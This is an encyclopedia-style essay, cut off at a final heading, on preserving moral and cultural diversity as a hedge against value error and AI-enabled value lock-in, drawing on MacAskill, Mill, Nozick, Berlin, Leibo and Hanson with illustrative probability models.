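# Preserving moral and cultural diversity as a hedge against value error

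## What it means to hedge against being wrong about values

Preserving moral and cultural diversity is one proposed safeguard against the possibility of *value error*, which means that the values guiding a society, or humanity as a whole, are seriously mistaken. The proposal belongs to longtermism, the part of ethics concerned with the very distant future, and to the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). It aims to preserve a variety of *value systems*, which are sets of views on what is good, right and important. One person may hold a value system, or a whole community may share it and carry it in its practices. Societies have recovered from value error before, usually slowly, but the new worry is that advanced AI could let one set of values direct the future permanently, so that nobody could correct the mistake after finding it. The idea is that if many value systems, communities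 and separately built AI models survive, a better set of values will still be available to adopt.

### How a whole society can be wrong

Slavery is the usual example of value error, because most societies accepted it for most of recorded history. In the essay series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) adds the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid ranking by birth. He and Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, stress that these arrangements grew out of prevailing moral beliefs rather than scarcity, and that often even the victims did not see them as wrong.

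In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues inductively from past societies, nearly all of which had a grave moral blind spot and failed to notice it. The Romans, who crucified people and kept slaves, called themselves civilised because they had given up human sacrifice. Present-day Westerners are in much the same position, aware of their moral progress but unable to see how much more is needed. Williams grants that some generation may be the first to get everything right. But he thinks its parents would probably have got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. The argument judges the past by present standards, which are themselves in doubt. This does little to weaken it, because if those standards wrongly condemn the Romans, then present society is in error.

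Williams's other argument is arithmetical. Suppose someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 separate questions (abortion, imprisonment, world poverty and so on), that current practice is not catastrophically wrong. If the questions are independent, that person's confidence that there is no catastrophic error among the 15 should be 0.95^15, or about 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of at least one. That chance would be only 5% if the 15 errors always occurred together, and 75% if no two could occur together. Williams leans towards a higher estimate because many possible errors exclude each other (a country cannot punish its criminals both far too harshly and far too leniently) and because a full list would have many more than 15 questions. A reader who suspects that moral mistakes cluster, since they often share a source, will estimate a lower chance.

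Factory farming is a leading candidate for a present-day moral error. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that tens of billions of animals live in misery every year, and that their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing of the last few centuries. Williams points out that if pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as humans, and the wrongness of killing rises in proportion to consciousness, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs, as Americans do each year, is as wrong as killing a million people.

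Digital minds may be a future example of value error. If AI systems turn out to have moral status and people keep treating them as property, the wrong could be enormous. But giving them full voting rights might also be an error, because a fast-growing digital population would soon outvote humans. On views that attach special importance to human values, almost everything worthwhile could then disappear.

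### Wrong by what standard

Moral realists think that there are facts about value which hold whatever anyone believes, and for them a society is in value error when its values depart from those facts. Antirealists deny that such facts exist but can still fear that the future will go against the values people would hold after careful reflection. MacAskill therefore suggests that where realists speak of the correct moral view, antirealists can speak of the preferences that some ideal process of reflection would yield. Williams, by contrast, writes for fellow realists, because he thinks that under relativism a whole society cannot be wrong about values.

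MacAskill's translation lets both moral realists and anti-realists worry about value error, but it changes what counts as an error. Moral facts, if they exist, are the same for everyone, whereas ideal reflection might lead two people to different values. A value error for one community might then not be an error for its neighbour.

### From moral uncertainty to option value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles rather than about facts that bear on them. Doubt about whether fish feel pain is empirical, for example, but someone who is sure that they do can still be morally uncertain about whether their pain matters.

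One response is to act on whichever moral theory seems likeliest and ignore the rest. Suppose, though, that a person has 49% credence that some animal species has moral standing, and can slightly benefit a human being by doing members of that species massive harm. The likeliest theory permits the act, yet it looks reckless. Many philosophers would instead weight each theory's verdict by its probability and choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

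EC(A) = p(T₁) × C₁(A) + p(T₂) × C₂(A) + …

Here p(T₁) is the person's credence in theory T₁, and C₁(A) is the strength of the reasons for act A if that theory is true. If the human benefit is 1 and the harm to the animals is 100, the act scores 1 − 0.49 × 100 = −48. Philosophers use the term "moral hedging" for considering the size of a possible wrong as well as its probability.

The philosophers Weatherson, Harman and Hedden oppose this method. They hold that what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles, regardless of what people believe about them. Harman argues that the alternative would excuse wrongdoers who were merely ignorant of basic morality. Another problem is that the numbers 1 and 100 above are arbitrary. A utilitarian and a believer in an absolute ban on killing share no obvious unit for comparing four extra deaths with one forbidden killing.

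Williams sees more practical limits to hedging. A person who is unsure whether animals matter can hedge by becoming a vegan. But a state that might be fighting too many foreign wars, or too few to rescue people from tyrants, has no safe option. Hedging against one catastrophe also uses resources needed to hedge against others, and nobody can take specific precautions against an error that nobody has thought of. He concludes that a society should prepare for unidentified errors by getting better at noticing its mistakes and staying able to correct them. This is a hedge, but it isn't yet an argument for diversity, because Williams hopes for a marketplace of ideas in which good moral principles outcompete bad ones and spread to everybody. A society that followed his advice perfectly could end up quite uniform.

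His emphasis on correction leads to a second idea, which comes from economics. *Option value* is the worth of keeping a choice open because one may later know better. The OECD describes a version called quasi-option value, which it credits to 1974 work by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. It arises when a decision-maker is uncertain, cannot undo the commitment, and can learn more by waiting. Suppose that a dam in a valley is worth 10, and the untouched valley is equally likely to be worth 16 or nothing. Someone who must choose today builds the dam, since 10 beats an expected 8. Someone who can wait to learn the valley's worth keeps it if it is worth 16 and builds if it is worth nothing, for an expected 13. Waiting is therefore worth 3, minus any loss from the delay.

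The US Congress nearly gave up a moral option of this kind in 1861, when it passed the Corwin Amendment to the Constitution in the hope of preventing a civil war. If the states had ratified it, the amendment would have taken away the federal government's power to abolish slavery and barred any later change on the matter. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, since they might turn out to be wrong.

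Keeping an option open does little good if the people who hold it will not use it well. In a debate over whether preventing human extinction keeps good choices open, *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* cites Brauner and Grosse-Holz's point that most of the expected harm lies in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would choose worse than people could today. Similarly, preserving a better value system somewhere in the world does nothing unless somebody with power cares about getting values right.

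### Why advanced AI could make values permanent

*Value lock-in* can be defined as an event or process after which one set of values directs the future and nobody can change it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill notes that this leaves out some central cases, in which the rulers could change their minds but never will. He prefers a definition by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, on which lock-in comes in degrees: before global value lock-in, powerful actors might adopt many different values, and afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set, which they are very unlikely to leave.

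Rulers have usually been willing to eliminate rival values. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. But rulers could not enforce their own values indefinitely, because they died, their heirs thought differently, and their institutions drifted from the founders' aims.

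Forethought describes how a world government, or one dominant power, might use AI to entrench a constitution. It would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do any intellectual work that people do, to understand the text and work to enforce it. It would then build the AI systems and robots that serve as army and police to obey that text, and store copies of the AGI in many places. As the systems in service learned and changed, the government could reload the original AGI and check the newer ones against it, much as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he meant. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that AI could search vast amounts of data for dissenters, and that a regime could rely on the loyalty of AI supporters in a way it never could with human ones.

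Death would also no longer limit how long a ruler's values stay in power. Forethought suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who can design their successors don't even need to live forever. Most future beings may be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and a regime would not need to surveil a population designed to approve of it. Even without a dictator, a well-meaning generation that built its own moral norms into its descendants would prevent them from correcting their parents' moral errors.

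Early decisions about resources could have a similar effect without anyone planning it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to seize, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely, and the rule for allocating them, such as first come, first served or an auction, would largely determine which values have power from then on. Forethought thinks this could happen soon after AI begins to speed up industry, since a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy. Early steps also don't have to be permanent to lead to lock-in. A government that secures itself for 10 years can use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40, which MacAskill calls reaching lock-in escape velocity.

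The economist Robin Hanson doubts much of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal yet often change their values, and that software rots even though it never dies. The scheme for checking AI systems against a stored original is a partial answer, because it does not rely on long life alone. But it rests on two large assumptions, that engineers can make an AGI faithful to a complicated text and that some power is secure enough to keep using the scheme, and nobody has shown either to be true. MacAskill claims only that such events are likely enough to plan for. His estimate that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover, is a personal judgement.

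### The long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord want humanity to postpone its irreversible choices. In the *long reflection*, people would first reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse to a low level, then spend a long time working out what is of value, and only then commit the universe's resources. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists estimates of its length from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. Diversity would help during this period, because people who deliberate from a single inherited outlook have less to compare and fewer living examples to learn from. Felix Stocker and Hanson object that this order cannot work, because making humanity safe would already require irreversible decisions about space, global government and the enhancement of minds, which people were supposed to reflect on first. Hanson also fears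 that any central power strong enough to restrain competition for so long would itself cause lock-in. In his book, MacAskill acknowledges a related difficulty, the lock-in paradox, in which society must fix some institutions in place to prevent values from being fixed more thoroughly.

### Variety between whom

People who call for diversity often don't specify what should differ from what. Individuals may disagree with their neighbours about how to live. Communities may have laws, schools and customs that reflect different values, even where the members of each community agree among themselves. *AI ecosystems*, which are sets of AI models with their own developers, training choices and users, may also differ from one another.

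Variety at one level does not guarantee variety at another. A large city can contain people with a wide range of opinions even if nobody there lives by rules that the surrounding society rejects. In a federation of strict religious villages, people may live by such rules but disagree little within each village. A dozen rival companies could train their models on much the same text towards much the same ideals.

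It also matters whether the diversity is preserved among individuals, communities or AI ecosystems. A person's private conviction is lost when they die unless someone else adopts it. A community can keep a practice going for centuries, but it may do so by stifling dissent, which reduces diversity among its own members even as it keeps the community distinct from others. AI ecosystems affect lock-in most directly, because models may come to do much of the advising and enforcing, and one developer's choices could then affect both individuals and communities.

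People take four positions on whether to preserve moral and cultural diversity. Supporters of the portfolio argument think a world with many value systems keeps more good futures possible than a uniform one, much as varied investments guard against the failure of one. Others want variety for reasons largely unrelated to hedging, either because they expect reasonable people to go on disagreeing or because they think cultures need rivals to keep them from decaying. Believers in convergence reply that good moral inquiry should end in agreement, so lasting disagreement is a sign of unfinished work. Defenders of limits argue that toleration can't extend to every value system, since the adherents of some would destroy the others if they could.

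## The portfolio argument for keeping many value systems

The portfolio argument takes its name from an imperfect comparison with investment. A share pays its owner whatever other investors think of it, but a good value system with few adherents does little for everyone else unless they adopt it too. Defenders of the argument therefore usually add that people who are free to observe different ways of life and choose among them will gradually move towards the better ones.

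### Mill's experiments of living

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the argument its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that people are fallible and that most of what they take for truth is half-truth, so disagreement does good until they become much better at seeing all sides of a question. He extends this from opinions to conduct and calls for "different experiments of living", which people undertake at their own risk and without injuring others. He thinks people can know what a way of life is worth only after somebody has lived it.

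Mill writes that few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others copied them. But he considers those few people indispensable, and a society that wants them has to preserve the freedom they need to develop. Over time it should become clear which unusual practices deserve to become customs.

Mill's historical evidence is Europe, whose classes and nations differed greatly and each found something valuable. They were intolerant and would gladly have forced one another onto their own paths, but such attempts rarely succeeded for long, and in time each group accepted the good things the others had found. Mill credits this "plurality of paths" with all of Europe's progress, and contrasts it with a China that he supposed had stood still for thousands of years under one wise set of customs. That view of China is a Victorian stereotype, and the history of one continent can't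 establish that variety caused its success. But Europe does show how variety can survive when hardly anybody wants it. It lasted there because no group was strong enough to end it, and advanced AI might remove that condition.

Mill also thought that uniformity would be hard to reverse. He saw the English increasingly reading the same things, going to the same places and hoping for the same things. He blamed education, faster communications, commerce and, above all, the power of public opinion. He warned that people had to resist early, because the demand for conformity grows as more people conform.

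Mill also argues that people need different ways of living because they differ in character at least as much as in the shape of their feet. A man can't get boots that fit unless somebody makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. This reason for variety isn't a hedge, because it would hold even if everyone knew everything about value.

### Societies that people can leave

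Robert Nozick built a political philosophy partly on this idea of fit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people vary too much for any one kind of community to be ideal for all of them, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) recounts. He concluded that the best society would be a "meta-utopia", a framework in which groups pursue their own visions of the good life, members can leave, and nobody can impose a vision on anyone else. *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia* quotes his claim that this framework "is equivalent to the minimal state", which does little beyond protecting people from force, theft and fraud. Nozick's framework permits variety but does not preserve it, because a minimal state would not tax anyone to keep a dwindling community alive.

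Scott Alexander's blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) imagines a similar world in more detail. A wizard discovers a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians start one, strict libertarians start another, and people who badly want to lose weight start a third, where nobody may leave an open box of doughnuts in a staff lounge. A united government stops the communities from invading one another, from causing harms that spill over (such as carbon emissions), and from broadcasting media to communities that don't want it.

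This government's most important job is to protect children, who didn't choose their community. Every child must take a class about the other islands and learn where to ask for free passage out. If a community tries to stop someone from leaving, the government destroys its city.

Alexander designed Archipelago to solve a problem within liberalism. Almost everyone accepts that the state may forbid direct harm, but people also want it to forbid indirect harms to the moral fabric of society, and they argue endlessly about which practices cause those harms. If each side has its own island, the sides don't have to resolve the argument. Neither Alexander's case nor Nozick's depends on anyone being mistaken about value, but their designs suit someone worried about value error because they let many systems run side by side and let people leave the bad ones.

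### The exploratory world and viatopia

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill explicitly argues for this hedge in the form of a *morally exploratory world*, where options stay open and moral views can improve. Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* lists its main ingredients: free speech so that better ideas can spread, "fairly free migration" so that people can leave worse societies for better ones, and charter cities, which have their own laws and can try different policies. Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes a further proposal for international norms that would stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market.

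MacAskill has since placed the idea in a broader framework. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines a *viatopia* as an intermediate stage at which society is on course for a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground and look around without knowing where they should end up. MacAskill contrasts this approach with utopianism, which designs an ideal society and aims straight for it, and has repeatedly produced ideals that later generations found appalling. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no way to rank the many huge problems he expects to arrive together with superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain).

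A viatopia would have the things that help a society wherever it is going, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many different futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise public deliberation so that better arguments win. In a reply on the EA Forum, David Mathers asks why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill uses the example of a teenager who has no career in mind but knows that a good education will help. This is a fair answer for goods like scientific knowledge, but it works less well for deliberation, because people disagree about what counts as doing it well.

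The Forum version of MacAskill's essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), adds a numerical test. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. He defines the best feasible outcome as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In a footnote, he lists Nozick's framework, Archipelago and the morally exploratory world as similar proposals, and says that the core idea, at least in his own version, is that individual free choice would lead the best societies to win out.

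### The chance that one system is right

Suppose the world contains 20 value systems, each with a 5% chance of being close to right. If those chances are independent, the chance that none is close to right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one is. If the world had kept only one of them, the chance would be 5%.

The assumption of independence is generous. Christianity and Islam share ancestors, liberals and socialists both draw on the Enlightenment, and all human moralities come from creatures with much the same evolved psychology. A mistake in a shared source would appear in everything that grew from it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all 20 systems stand or fall together. The chance that at least one is right is then

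0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 5% ≈ 35%

The chance that at least one of the 20 systems is right could also be higher than 64%, because systems that contradict one another cannot all be right. If exactly one had to be right, their separate 5% chances would add up to 100%. But nobody has grounds to assume that one of them is right, since the right values may be ones that no existing community holds.

A value system therefore adds most to the portfolio when its errors have different origins from those of the other systems, so twenty nearly identical moralities would protect against error little better than one.

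### What a right minority can do

So far the model only gives the chance that somebody is right. Suppose next that each system permanently controls a twentieth of the world's resources, and that the value of the future is proportional to the share in the hands of people with the right values. The expected value, as a fraction of the best possible future, is

20 × 5% × 1/20 = 5%

A world that put all its resources into one of the systems, chosen at random, would have the same expected value. Dividing the resources only makes the result less variable. The undivided world has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, while the divided world has a 36% chance of achieving nothing and a 64% chance of a modest success, usually a twentieth or a tenth of what was possible. An investor would pay for that reduction in risk, but it has no value to someone who judges futures by their expected value, as MacAskill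 does in his definition of viatopia.

Diversity raises the expected value only if something lets a minority with the right values achieve more than its share. *Moral trade*, in which parties with different moral views make exchanges that each regards as improving the world, could do this. So could diminishing returns in value, where the first few well-run societies matter more than later ones. If value rises with the square root of resources, for example, a twentieth of the resources yields about 22% of the possible value. The expected value of the divided world is then about 17%, while that of the single gamble remains 5%. Whether returns diminish is itself a moral question. A classical utilitarian would say they don't, since on that view the billionth happy life counts as much as the first.

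Mill and MacAskill rely mainly on good values spreading. Suppose that a right minority, if there is one, has a 20% chance of persuading everyone else, and that otherwise the shares stay fixed. The expected value is then

0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 5% ≈ 17%

This is more than three times the value of the single gamble. If there is also a 50% chance that all the systems succeed or fail together, it drops to about 11%.

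Contact between communities affects both halves of this calculation, because it gives a minority that is right an audience but also leads communities to copy one another's mistakes. If close contact doubles the chance of persuasion to 40% but also introduces the 50% chance of a common fate, the expected value is 0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × 5%, which is again about 17%. The added risk of shared error cancels the gain from persuasion. Archipelago's ban on unwanted broadcasts keeps the islands' errors more independent, but it also makes it harder for an island with better values to convince the rest.

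Assuming equal chances is another simplification, because most people think some value systems are much likelier to be right than others. Suppose one favourite has a 24% chance and the other 19 have 4% each. A uniform world that adopted the favourite would have an expected value of 24%. A world that divided its resources equally would reach only about 17%, even with the same 20% chance of persuasion, so a person with a clear favourite would prefer uniformity to equal shares.

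But a portfolio doesn't have to be divided equally. If the favourite has 81% of the resources and each of the other 19 systems has 1%, the expected value is about 20% without persuasion and about 29% with it, and the higher figure beats uniformity. Preserving the 19 minorities lowers the expected value by about four percentage points if nobody ever changes their mind, but it keeps open the option of adopting one of their systems later. This assumes that a community with 1% of the resources can persuade as well as one with 5%. If it can, the portfolio argument supports preserving many minorities at a modest loss of expected value, but it doesn't support treating all value systems as equally credible.

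On these invented numbers, it is also hard for variety alone to create a viatopia. The original model, with 20 equally likely systems, reaches MacAskill's threshold of 50% only if a minority with the right values has about a 76% chance of persuading everyone. With the 50% chance of a common fate, even certain persuasion would bring the model to only 35%. A society in that position would have to invent better value systems as well as preserve the ones it has, which is one reason Mill wanted new experiments and not only the protection of old customs.

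### Whether better societies would win

Persuasion helps only if the right values win more often than they would by chance. If one of the 20 equally likely systems eventually took over the world, and the winner were effectively random, the expected value would again be 5%. If the traits that help a society win also tended to make its values worse, the expected value would be even lower, and a world of competing value systems would be worse than a world with one system chosen at random.

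Migration is supposed to do much of the sorting in Archipelago and the morally exploratory world, but Alexander himself doubts that people will move for the sake of better rules. Canada speaks the same language as the United States, is about as rich, and has policies that many Americans say they prefer, yet very few of them move there. Moving between American states is easier still, but few people do it for political reasons. Most people who move do so for business or family, and those who stay are tied down by property, friends and jobs. In Slate Star Codex he concludes that Archipelago isn't a practical plan, though he thinks online subcultures could bring the world somewhat closer to it.

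When people move, they often go to richer societies, so a rich society with bad values could attract newcomers for generations. *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, lists immigration alongside conquest and population growth as ways for a culture to become more powerful, and warns that faster economic growth does not make a society morally superior.

Temptation is another problem. Alexander recalls that when he was on a diet and his colleagues left free doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, he could not help taking several. He adds that tobacco advertising leads more people to choose a habit that gives them cancer. A society that perfected such temptations could attract millions of willing residents who would, on reflection, have preferred to live somewhere without them.

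Migration also reflects the judgement only of those who can migrate. Slaves could not leave, and neither can animals in factory farms or people who have not been born yet. A free migrant might find a slave society very comfortable. Several leading examples of value error, past and present, are wrongs done to beings who cannot leave, so even perfectly free movement among everybody else would tend not to reveal the mistakes that a hedge is most needed for.

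Markets have a similar weakness. In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, a commenter, Simon, proposes competitive markets as a route to viatopia. Ord replies that the standard theorem about them guarantees less than people think. Under the theorem, perfect markets reach a state in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, but a world with one very happy person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that condition. Simon also suggests preserving many types of civilisation and designing the competition between them so that those with higher welfare tend to grow. This would repair the argument if it worked, but the designers would first have to know how to recognise welfare, which the experiment was partly meant to find out.

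MacAskill doesn't trust open competition either. He writes in the 2022 book that under complete laissez-faire, the ideologies that bring the most military power and try to eliminate their competitors would suppress all the others. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would congratulate themselves on their moral progress. He wants reason, reflection and empathy to decide which values spread, with rules that restrain force. But someone has to enforce those rules, and Hanson's fear that a strong central power would itself cause lock-in applies to Archipelago's government as much as to any other.

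People also have to recognise better arguments when they hear them. Wei Dai, another commenter on the essay, objects that people disagree strongly about which moral arguments are better, that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well, and that they often adopt values to gain status. He thinks AI could make all this worse, and he sees no solution without a breakthrough in understanding how to reason about philosophy.

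*Moral Teleology*, a book-length theory of moral progress, is more hopeful. It argues that cultural evolution produced many of the moral changes that people now welcome, and that the right institutions can keep pushing societies to improve. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill are more doubtful. They don't think present moral agreement or past moral progress is good reason to expect most people to converge on what is best and be motivated to pursue it. MacAskill's summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, notes that many people believe in convergence so firmly that they would expect a near-best future even under a single world ruler.

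A portfolio adds little if the ruler would find the right values unaided. It also adds little, except through trade or diminishing returns, if people never change their values for good reasons. The argument from spreading is strongest between these extremes, where people probably wouldn't discover the right values by themselves but have a fair chance of adopting them after seeing others live by them.

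### Communities that do not want to explore

The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks that MacAskill's account of how values spread leaves out most of politics. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, Schliesser (2022) criticises the book's history of abolition for centring on Quaker campaigners such as Benjamin Lay and giving little space to the Haitian revolution or the American Civil War. He complains that even the book's "political experimentalism" amounts to more cultural and intellectual diversity, with hardly any interest in institutions. He also says that MacAskill wrongly credits Mill with the idea of a marketplace of ideas in which the best ones win. Mill's chapter on individuality partly supports him, since it describes a public that resents unusual people and will crush them unless somebody defends them. If abolition needed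 wars and revolts as well as arguments, then whether a minority that is right succeeds depends partly on power, and modelling its success as a chance of peaceful persuasion is too simple.

Schliesser's later criticism, in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), concerns people who don't want to take part in moral exploration. He distinguishes preserving many values to avoid early lock-in from accepting that some moral disagreement is deeply entrenched. Accepting this means tolerating people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk, and Schliesser argues that MacAskill has no political or social theory that takes them seriously. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who holds in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that people's basic interest lies in not having to serve ends they find repugnant, rather than in choosing their own. Schliesser predicts that a movement that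 plans humanity's moral progress without asking for consent will offend many consciences and meet resistance, or worse.

MacAskill has a partial reply. In one of the good futures in his book, people don't agree on morality, but they work out their own visions of a good society, then cooperate and trade until the result is good enough for everyone. Reason interprets this as peaceful toleration. The portfolio argument also gives him a reason to protect closed-minded communities, because the chance that a value system is right doesn't depend on whether its adherents are curious about others. A community that ignores the outside world may keep a good practice after everyone else has abandoned it.

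This explains why an explorer should tolerate a closed community, but not why the closed community should accept the explorer's rules. MacAskill may see free speech and free migration as neutral conditions, but a strict religious village trying to keep its young people may see them as an attack. The village would find Archipelago's compulsory class for children even harder to accept. The book review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* points out that openness and flexibility are themselves controversial values, which future generations may regret, though it still considers openness the most prudent way to respect their autonomy. To answer Schliesser fully, MacAskill would have to say which of these rules a closed community must accept, and who has the authority to insist on them.

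## Two other reasons for variety: lasting disagreement and cultural selection

In the portfolio argument, value systems are rival answers to a single question, and we should preserve many of them in case most are wrong. Some people want variety because they doubt that the question has a single answer. Others want it because competition between cultures used to weed out bad customs, and they fear that it no longer does.

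### Goods that conflict

Isaiah Berlin, a philosopher and historian of ideas at Oxford, gave the best-known account of value pluralism in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* and returned to it thirty years later in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*. He held that there are many real goods, that some of them conflict, and that no common measure settles how much of one to give up for another. Complete liberty for the strong destroys the weak, so a society must give up some liberty to have some equality, and reasonable societies differ on how much. Whole ways of life can also conflict. Berlin credited Machiavelli with noticing that nobody can combine the pride and ruthlessness that made the Roman republic great with the humility that Christians admire.

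Berlin concluded that a perfect society, in which all good things exist together, is both unattainable and incoherent. He also thought the ideal was dangerous, because almost any sacrifice seems justified if it will bring about a perfect and permanent society.

If Berlin was right, variety has a different purpose. Under the portfolio argument, losing a value system means losing only a small chance of being right. On Berlin's view, several value systems may each contain a real good that the others lack, so the end of one can be a definite loss even if its replacement is also good. Better reasoning wouldn't remove the disagreement, because two people can agree that justice and mercy both matter and still run their courts differently.

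### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go further than Berlin in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity. They argue that much work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals) depends on an unstated assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs, values and plans. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence. If it is true, lasting moral disagreement is a sign that somebody has made a mistake.

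The word "axiom" is a comparison with Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometers can replace that axiom with another and still get a consistent geometry, such as the geometry of a sphere. Leibo and colleagues suspect that AI safety can similarly do without convergence. The choice of axiom still matters, because plane geometry gives wrong answers on a sphere.

They reject the axiom partly because many disagreements seem to persist even when people have education, information and time to think. They add that people learn most of their society's rules without knowing what the rules are for, so they can't reliably tell rules that cooperation depends on from merely local customs. They extend the doubt to questions of fact, because communities also differ over what counts as good evidence.

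Lasting disagreement is weak evidence against the axiom, because the axiom is about ideal conditions that nobody has observed. It is a better reason not to rely on convergence when designing institutions for actual people.

### Living together without agreeing

Leibo and colleagues take their alternative from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly. Each patch is a community with its own norms. The stitches are conventions and institutions, such as traffic laws, courts and parliaments, that let people cooperate without sharing values. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together because they follow the same rules of the chamber. Someone who loses a court case may comply out of respect for the procedure, fear of punishment or habit. The main danger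 is that one community, whether controlled by people or AI systems, becomes strong enough to dominate the rest.

For AI design, this means judging a system by whether its behaviour suits its setting. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but unacceptable from technical support. A single system that must avoid offending people anywhere will be bland, and Leibo and colleagues think it will also be less useful than specialised systems of equal ability. They want developers to give AI systems more information about their setting and to let communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. Systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval, and users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over them. Many of these systems could start from one general model, whose provider would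 maintain basic safeguards. The variety might then be shallow, since a mistake in the shared model could reach every community.

It is harder to explain on this view what is lost when a value system disappears. A supporter of the portfolio argument can answer that humanity has lost a chance of being right. But if there is no truth for a value system to be close to, its disappearance only reduces variety, and perhaps makes society easier to hold together. The view also seems to give no reason to change an atrocious norm that causes no open conflict. A slave society can be stable for centuries if the slaves are too frightened to rebel, and Leibo and colleagues list coercion among the things that can hold a society together.

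They deny that every practice is acceptable. Societies can condemn war crimes and enforce rules that protect pluralism, provided they defend these as practical principles rather than timeless truths. This gives societies grounds to condemn atrocities that threaten coexistence, but it is less clear that it gives them grounds to condemn slavery where slavery is stable. A better reply starts from the question they want AI researchers to ask, "How can we live together?" Slaves are among the people who have to live together, so a norm that silences them suppresses a conflict without managing it. This reply works only for someone who already counts slaves as part of "we". Rorty accepted that limit. He thought moral progress consisted largely of people coming to see more outsiders as "one of us", and that no neutral argument could force them to.

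Berlin can answer both objections more easily because he thought values were objective. On his view, a real good can be lost when a way of life dies out, and a practice that serves no recognisable human good does not count as another reasonable option.

### Hanson's cultural drift

Robin Hanson has a different worry, which he calls *cultural drift*. He thinks the norms of the world's dominant culture are becoming worse at helping it survive, and that too little is left to correct them.

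Hanson starts from the idea that humans owe their success to cultural evolution, in which people copy one another and groups with useful habits outlast the rest. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes habits that are easy to vary individually, such as a business practice, from norms and marks of status that a whole society enforces. A couple who think their society has the wrong norms about marriage can do little about it alone. Hanson infers that such norms improve mainly when societies with better ones replace societies with bad ones. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, a podcast interview, he compares this to business, where he claims that most innovation in an industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones. He also claims that company cultures usually decay even though managers have the money and power to fix them.

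This process needs enough cultures, and enough pressure on them, to keep up with changes in their surroundings and in their own norms. Hanson writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were reluctant to change, and war, famine and disease soon removed those that went badly wrong. These cultures merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into one elite world culture. Cultures now rarely die because of wealth, health and peace. The world economy doubles in less than 20 years, whereas the population once took about a thousand years to double, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Because all four conditions have worsened, Hanson expects norms to drift away from what once kept societies going.

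The claim that cultures are merging is open to dispute. Hanson grants that people enjoy foreign food, clothes and holidays, but says they don't accept different values about gender, family or religion. A reader of Overcoming Bias replies that merging has already peaked, because China has risen and the internet is splitting into separate communities. The response there is that people in different online subcultures still live under the same laws. *Why globalization might be pushing cultures farther apart* reports new data on which cultures are becoming less alike. Hanson's broad history doesn't measure similarity, so good data of this kind would count heavily against him.

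### What falling fertility shows

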